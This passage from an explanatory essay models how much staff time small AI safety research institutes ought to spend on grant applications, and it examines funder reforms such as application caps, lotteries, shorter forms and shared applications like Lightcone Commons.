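| 45 minutes | 25% | 2 hours | $750 | about $4,700 |
| 20 hours, known funder | 50% | 10 hours | $7,500 | about $47,000 |
| 15 hours, new foundation | 25% | 10 hours | $10,500 | about $66,000 |
| 60 hours | 25% | 20 hours | $39,000 | about $244,000 |
| 120 hours | 25% | 40 hours | $78,000 | about $488,000 |
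| 60 hours, crowded round | 6% | 20 hours | $153,000 | about $956,000 |

The last column is rough because protection doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the grant. The first $50,000 might not be enough to keep even one researcher, while the next $100,000 might save the team. A small replacement grant could be worth less than 16 cents per dollar, and a grant that pays for exactly the people the institute most needs to keep could be worth more.

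The chance of success often matters more than the length of the form. Manifund reports that 33 of 581 applications to grantmaking.ai's first round in 2026 shared $1 million, an average of about $30,300 each. That is $1,721 per application submitted. At $150 an hour, an applicant with average odds should have put no more than about 11 hours into it, even if the grant required no reporting. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a program for research on AI systems that accept correction, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. By the same calculation, the limit was less than nine hours.

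Larger grants can justify much more work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.1 million across 115 grants in its main 2026 round, an average of about $549,000. For a grant of that size, a 60-hour application with 20 hours of reporting would be worthwhile even with a 2% chance of success. A few very large grants could pull up the average, though, so a small institute should base its estimate on the amount it could realistically expect.

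Some funders publish how much money their grantees receive per hour of required work. The Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Grant Processes* gives the median in pounds. If that figure is below the value of an hour of the director's time, applying is not worthwhile for the institute. If it is only slightly above, the hours spent on failed applications will probably bring the true return below that value.

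Some of the smallest grants are not worth the staff time it takes to apply for them. One charity told Giving Evidence about a 60-page form for a £500 grant. If each page took ten minutes, the form would take ten hours, and even an applicant certain to win would receive only £50 per hour of work.

The smallest grant worth pursuing for a charity can be far less than the combined cost to everyone involved. Plinth's *46% of grants cost more than they're worth* uses rough figures for small UK charities, some of them guesses. With six applicants for each grant, two days of work per application and £500 of reporting, winning a grant costs a charity about £1,900 on average. Adding the funder's staff time and the time of people who read the guidelines but never applied brings the total to £6,600. A charity can therefore gain from a £3,000 grant even though the combined cost is more than twice that.

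A grant below the minimum can still be worthwhile if it leads to a larger one. Suppose a $20,000 grant costs $39,000 to win but gives the institute an extra 20% chance of a $250,000 grant later. That chance is worth $50,000, minus a fifth of the cost of the work needed to get the larger grant. If that work takes another 100 hours, the deduction is $3,000, so the small grant is worth $67,000 in all. But the director needs some reason to believe the 20% estimate, such as the funder's record of giving larger grants to several earlier recipients. A grant too small to finish the work can also keep people on a project for months without producing the results they need for the next grant, as Coordinal's founder found.

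## Why applicants together spend too much, and what funders can change

A grant can be well worth the work for the institute that wins it and still cost applicants too much in total, because most funders give away about the same amount however hard people work on their proposals. Suppose ten similar institutes compete for one $250,000 grant, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total hours spent applying. If each spends 20 hours, each has a 10% chance. If one spends 40 hours instead, its chance rises to 18% and the others' chances fall to 9%. The extra 20 hours cost it $3,000, at $150 an hour, and raise its expected funding by about $20,000. The other nine have the same reason to work longer. Once all ten spend 40 hours, each is back to a 10% chance, and together they have spent another $30,000 worth of staff time.

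The loss is smaller when fundraising brings new money into a field. If a director persuades a donor to fund AI safety research instead of buying a yacht, no other research group loses a grant. An application to a fund that already spends its whole budget on AI safety mostly affects which group gets the money.

### The simplest contest

Economists call this kind of competition a contest: people spend effort to improve their chance at a prize, and the losers don't get their effort back. Myers (2022), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, solves the simplest case, in which n equal applicants compete for one prize worth V. If one applicant spends x and the others together spend S, that applicant can expect to gain:

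V × x ÷ (x + S) − x

It pays to keep adding effort until another dollar's worth raises the expected prize by only a dollar. That happens when V × S ÷ (x + S)² = 1. The applicants are equal, so the others together spend (n − 1) times x, which gives:

spending per applicant = V(n − 1) ÷ n²

spending by all applicants = V(n − 1) ÷ n

For a $250,000 grant, the results are:

| Applicants | Each spends | All spend | Share of the grant | Expected gain for each |
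|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $62,500 | $125,000 | 50% | $62,500 |
| 4 | $46,875 | $187,500 | 75% | $15,625 |
| 10 | $22,500 | $225,000 | 90% | $2,500 |
| 20 | $11,875 | $237,500 | 95% | $625 |

With ten applicants, their combined work on applications is worth 90% of the grant. If all ten agreed to spend half as much, each would still have a 10% chance of winning, and each applicant's expected gain would rise from $2,500 to $13,750. But if one institute broke the agreement and spent $58,000, it would have a 36% chance and an expected gain of about $33,000. One director can't solve the problem by spending less, because the other applicants would win more often.

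Real applicants spend far less than this. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt and colleagues, 2026) surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members in four British research funding schemes. The average application requested £849,000 and cost about £24,000, including the reviewers' time. Since 23% of applications succeeded, the process cost 13% of the money awarded, and applicants bore 89% of that cost. Only 11% of the people contacted responded, but a 2006 study of the British research councils also found 13%, and the Australian survey by Herbert and colleagues found 14%.

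A success rate of 23% means a little over four applicants per grant, and the simple model predicts that together they will spend 77% of the grant's amount. The British figure may be lower because academics don't value a grant at its full amount. If they valued it at a tenth of that, as the typical professor in Bertolotti and colleagues' survey did, the prediction would fall to about 8%, much closer to the British figure. Extra hours may also improve an applicant's chances less than the model assumes, as the American and Australian surveys suggested.

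If the first explanation is right, small institutes have more to lose from a contest than universities do, because a director who needs a grant to meet payroll has reason to work much harder on the application than a tenured professor does.

### When some ideas are better than others

The simplest contest model treats all applicants as equally good, so the funder might as well choose at random. Gross and Bergstrom (2018), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, built a model in which ideas differ in value. Researchers know how good their own ideas are, but the funder sees only proposals. A strong proposal takes less work when the idea behind it is good, so proposals help the funder choose. Their main example also assumes that writing a proposal sharpens researchers' thinking enough to make up for a third of the work, and that reviewers are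 better at spotting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones.

As funders accept a smaller share of proposals, the average winning idea gets better, but in the paper's examples the wasted work eventually grows faster than the ideas improve. The reason is clearest when reviewers never make mistakes. Every winner then has to write a proposal so strong that the best loser wouldn't find it worth matching. If half the applicants win, the best loser has a mediocre idea and gives up early. But if only one applicant in a large field wins, the runner-up's idea is nearly as good, so the winner has to do almost as much work as the grant is worth. Imperfect reviewers reduce the waste, because polishing a proposal helps less when the result depends partly on luck.

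Gross and Bergstrom also allow for researchers who want grants for promotion or prestige. In their model, these motives make all applicants work harder on proposals without changing who wins, and can cause a funding program to prevent more science than it funds. A director's fear that the organization will close could have a similar effect.

The model is more useful for the direction of these effects than for their size, because Gross and Bergstrom chose illustrative numbers rather than fitting them to data. They also leave out reviewers' time and the chance to send a rejected proposal to another funder.

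Myers replies that proposals can produce ideas that benefit other people, a benefit applicants ignore when they decide how long to work. Gross and Bergstrom count only what the applicant gets from writing a proposal, and an applicant who gets more will write more. If an hour of proposal writing helps other people more than it burdens the applicant, a contest does more good than a free lottery, and more competitors can make the contest better still.

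His evidence comes from 2,640 US professors, who expected to spend an average of seven hours a week on fundraising over the next five years. In most versions of the analysis, professors who planned more fundraising didn't plan significantly less research than others who expected similar funding and similar amounts of other work. In one version that did show a loss, an extra hour of fundraising went with about six minutes less research, compared with about 20 minutes less for an extra hour of teaching or other duties. But if research and other work stay the same while fundraising goes up, the working week gets longer, so the professors may have been planning to write their proposals in the evenings.

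Myers also cites a survey in which scientists said 38% of their proposal time contributed directly to their scholarship. That is plausible given Pollitt and colleagues' breakdown, in which background reading and early data analysis took 14% of the preparation time, research design another 14%, and the main scientific case 30%.

### What happens when AI makes proposals cheaper

In the simplest contest, cheaper writing saves applicants nothing. If an AI tool halves the cost of improving a proposal, each applicant makes twice as many improvements and spends as much as before. If cheaper writing also attracts more applicants, the applicants together spend more. When the number of applicants rises from 10 to 20, each one's expected gain from a $250,000 grant falls from $2,500 to $625.

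The number of applications has grown. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports figures the institute collected from 12 research funders in six countries. Applications rose 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 2025 they were 57% above the 2022 level. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

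Most of the Marie Curie increase came in a single year. According to Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*, proposals rose from 10,360 in 2024 to about 17,000 in the next round, and the success rate fell from 16.4% to 9.6%. Researchers now write more than ten applications for each fellowship awarded, up from about six. Unless AI has cut the time each application takes by at least 41%, applicants together spend more time per fellowship than before.

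AI probably explains part of the increase. The researchers behind the 12-funder figures suspect it played a large role, but Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) quotes them as saying they can't yet pinpoint its effect. Success rates can also fall for other reasons. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the number of researchers who won the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fell from 7,720 to 5,885 in a year. NIH leaders partly blamed a new policy of paying for multi-year grants up front, which left less money for new grants.

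AI may also make proposals harder to tell apart. Bulla and Mikula report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that only about 5% of Marie Curie proposals now fall below the quality threshold, down from about 20% in earlier years. Some proposals that scored 97 out of 100 still didn't win funding. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, this much luck would discourage applicants from polishing their proposals, but only if they realize how large a role it plays.

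There is some evidence that AI-assisted writing helps applicants win. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, estimated AI use from the wording of proposal summaries at two large US universities. Among proposals by the same researchers, heavier AI use was associated with a success rate about four percentage points higher at NIH, but with no difference at the National Science Foundation. They don't claim that AI caused the difference, and if it did, the advantage should shrink as more applicants use AI. Proposals that used more AI also more closely resembled work the agency had recently funded, which could be a drawback for an institute whose main selling point is an unusual research plan.

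### Bans and caps

Since September 25, 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from any one lead researcher, after finding researchers using AI to submit more than 40 in a single round. Under the same policy, it won't consider applications that AI has substantially developed (NIH, 2025). Such a ban is difficult to enforce because AI detectors wrongly flag a lot of human writing, as Geraint Rees of University College London says in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*.

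The NIH cap affects few people, since most lead researchers never submit six applications a year. It protects reviewers from a flood of proposals but does little to reduce the hours a typical applicant spends on each one.

On April 16, 2026, the European Research Council (ERC), Europe's main funder of basic research, announced longer waits before unsuccessful applicants could reapply. Researchers objected, and the ERC softened some of the changes less than two weeks later. The University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme* says that an applicant may still normally submit only one proposal under the new rules.

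How much applicants save under a cap depends on how hard the remaining ones work. If each application takes a fixed 60 hours, cutting the number from 20 to 10 halves the total time. In the simplest contest model, the remaining 10 work harder because their chances are better, so total spending falls only from 95% of the prize to 90%. The actual saving is probably between these two.

### Shorter forms

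Two public funders tried to reduce applicants' work by asking for shorter proposals, with disappointing results. Australia's health research council halved the length of its application in 2014, but researchers then spent more time on their proposals, according to Gross and Bergstrom. The surveys were from different years, so other things may have changed, and applicants may have needed time to learn the new form. In 2012, two biology divisions of the US National Science Foundation replaced two full rounds a year with one annual round that began with a short proposal. The total workload hardly fell, and the divisions later dropped the system.

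Foundations have been more successful at cutting the time applicants spend, judging by the fall in proposal hours at the 61 US funders that Malmgren compared. Perhaps competition was weaker there, since an existing grantee who expects a renewal has less reason to spend the saved hours polishing the proposal.

A short first stage saves a lot of time only if applicants spend little time on it. Suppose 100 institutes apply for ten grants with a 60-hour form, which takes 6,000 hours. If they first fill in a 15-hour form and the funder invites 25 of them to complete the long one, the total falls to 3,000 hours. But if applicants spend 45 hours on the first form because so much depends on it, the total is 6,000 hours again. Pollitt and colleagues cite a study of New Zealand's Marsden Fund in which first-stage proposals took three-quarters of all the time spent writing.

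Some popular cuts to application requirements would save little time, even if applicants didn't use that time for something else. The British government has promised to remove or reduce requirements for letters of support in research applications, but these letters took only 4% of preparation time in Pollitt and colleagues' survey. Budgets, justifications of costs, data plans and similar documents took 18%. A funder that gives unrestricted money could do without most of those documents, because it doesn't need to approve a separate budget for each project.

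### Lotteries, longer grants and lighter reports

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. If a third of the qualifying proposals win, a place in the draw is worth a third of a grant. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, applicants then spend a third of what they would if every qualifying proposal won. But the average winning project is somewhat worse, because the best proposal has no better chance than one that barely qualified. New Zealand's Health Research Council and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation have used partial lotteries for riskier research. When Gross and Bergstrom wrote, they knew of no study comparing the efficiency of lotteries and ordinary competitions.

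When only 10% of applications succeed, an organization's payroll already depends heavily on luck, and a lottery would take less time to enter. A director might still reasonably dislike having payroll depend on a random draw.

Longer grants probably save applicants time at foundations, because they mean fewer applications and the hours spent on each seem to rise much more slowly than grant size. They would save no time if applicants worked twice as hard for a prize twice as large, as they would in the simplest model of a contest. Switching to longer grants can hurt people who apply during the change, as it did NIH's applicants in 2025. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, is also moving part of its money into larger and longer awards, as one of eight measures it began introducing in October 2026.

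Competition is less likely to cancel out the time saved by lighter reports, because the grantee already has the grant. At the median US foundation, grantees spend six hours a year on reporting, so an institute with three such grants would save 18 hours a year if the funders dropped the reports. The saving is small but fairly certain, at least if the funder ignores reports when it decides on renewals, as Coefficient Giving says it does.

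Funders can also choose people based on their past work. Gross and Bergstrom suggest rewarding finished research, because applicants who compete by doing good research produce something useful even when they lose. They add that funders could seek out promising researchers themselves, and much of the money in AI safety is already given out this way. But people with a track record then get most of the money, and new groups struggle to build one. Institutes may also start competing for funders' attention by making more trips to San Francisco and spending more time at conferences.

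### One application for many funders

AI safety has gone further than most fields in letting several funders consider the same application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does this with its S-process, and Lightcone Commons has opened a version of it to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year.

An institute applies once, and several evaluators then judge how useful different amounts of money would be to each applicant, rather than just approving or rejecting a proposal. An evaluator might think that the first $100,000 for an institute would do more good than any other grant in the round, but that the next $100,000 would do more good elsewhere. Funders choose which evaluators to trust and with how much money, or they can judge the applications themselves. Software combines these choices into a list of grants.

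When two funders want to support the same institute, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets for giving. Suppose one has $10 million to give away and would give the institute up to $100,000, while the other has $5 million and would give up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, so the first funder pays about $66,700 and the second about $33,300. The second then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The institute gets $150,000 in all, the amount the second funder wanted it to have.

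No funder or evaluator can block a grant that another wants to make, so an institute with an unusual plan needs to convince only one evaluator with enough money behind them. This may be easier than writing a proposal that nobody on a committee dislikes.

*Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka's announcement, lists several changes from the SFF's version. Applicants no longer need a Speculation Grant to compete on equal terms in the main round. Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look through every application. At the SFF, at least one evaluator investigates each application, but Lightcone Commons guarantees only that a screening team will read it and rate it from one to five stars, so an institute in an unfashionable area could get less attention than before.

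The form has four required sections: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and practical details. The announcement gives no estimate of how long the form takes to complete. For its earlier program, described in *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Lightcone aimed for an application that took one to two hours and offered group sessions for people who might overthink it.

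If 500 groups each spent two hours applying to a $20 million round, their time would be worth $150,000, under 1% of the money. At 60 hours each, it would be worth $4.5 million, or more than 22%. Some applicants would probably spend more than two hours. Coordinal's founder said that applicants can't really keep to suggested limits, and Lightcone Commons lets people keep editing after they submit.

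A shared form moves some of the work from applicants to evaluators. Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct and keeps another 3% to run the platform, so a $20 million round would cost its funders up to $1 million on top of the grants. That could be good value if it replaces several applications from each of hundreds of institutes. But a shared form also makes it easy for everyone to apply to every funder, so each institute faces more competitors.

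### Slow decisions

A two-hour application is little help to an institute that runs out of money before it gets an answer. Lightcone Commons planned a round every three months, with a deadline two months before each decision. A commenter pointed out that applicants could wait two to five months. An institute that missed the first deadline, August 23, 2026, by a day would have expected an answer around January 23, 2027. The money might have taken another month to arrive, so the institute would have needed about six months of runway.

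Habryka replied that the average wait should fall to about two months after the first round. He said he hoped to hold monthly rounds from early 2027, with decisions in two to three weeks. The first round was already running late by November 1.

Large public funders aren't obviously faster. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* gives a median of 127 days for UKRI's targeted calls in 2025–26, which the agency wants to reduce to 60. One of its methods, having applicants review one another's proposals, can speed up decisions but gives applicants more work.

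Lightcone Commons handles urgent cases better by letting a funder give a trusted person a budget for making grants immediately. If that person gives an institute $10,000 and the institute wins $50,000 in the next round, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into the person's budget and the institute receives the other $40,000. If the institute wins nothing, it keeps the $10,000. Habryka aims for most successful applicants in later rounds to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying.

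### How much a funder should ask

Short application forms give evaluators less information. Habryka tells new evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of work at the start. An evaluator who spent 50 hours reading 500 applications would have six minutes for each, which is hardly enough to judge an unfamiliar research plan. Evaluators may then rely on reputation and mutual friends, so groups that are already well known could save the most time.

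More questions can therefore be worth the applicants' time. Ten more hours from each of 500 applicants would cost $750,000, which is worthwhile in a $20 million round if the answers make the grants at least 3.75% more useful. But the answers wouldn't change the result for most applicants. If evaluators asked only the 50 groups closest to the cut-off, the extra questions would cost $75,000, and a gain of less than 0.4% would justify them. The questions would also give groups like Apart, whose leaders often learned of funders' doubts only after a decision, a chance to respond in time.
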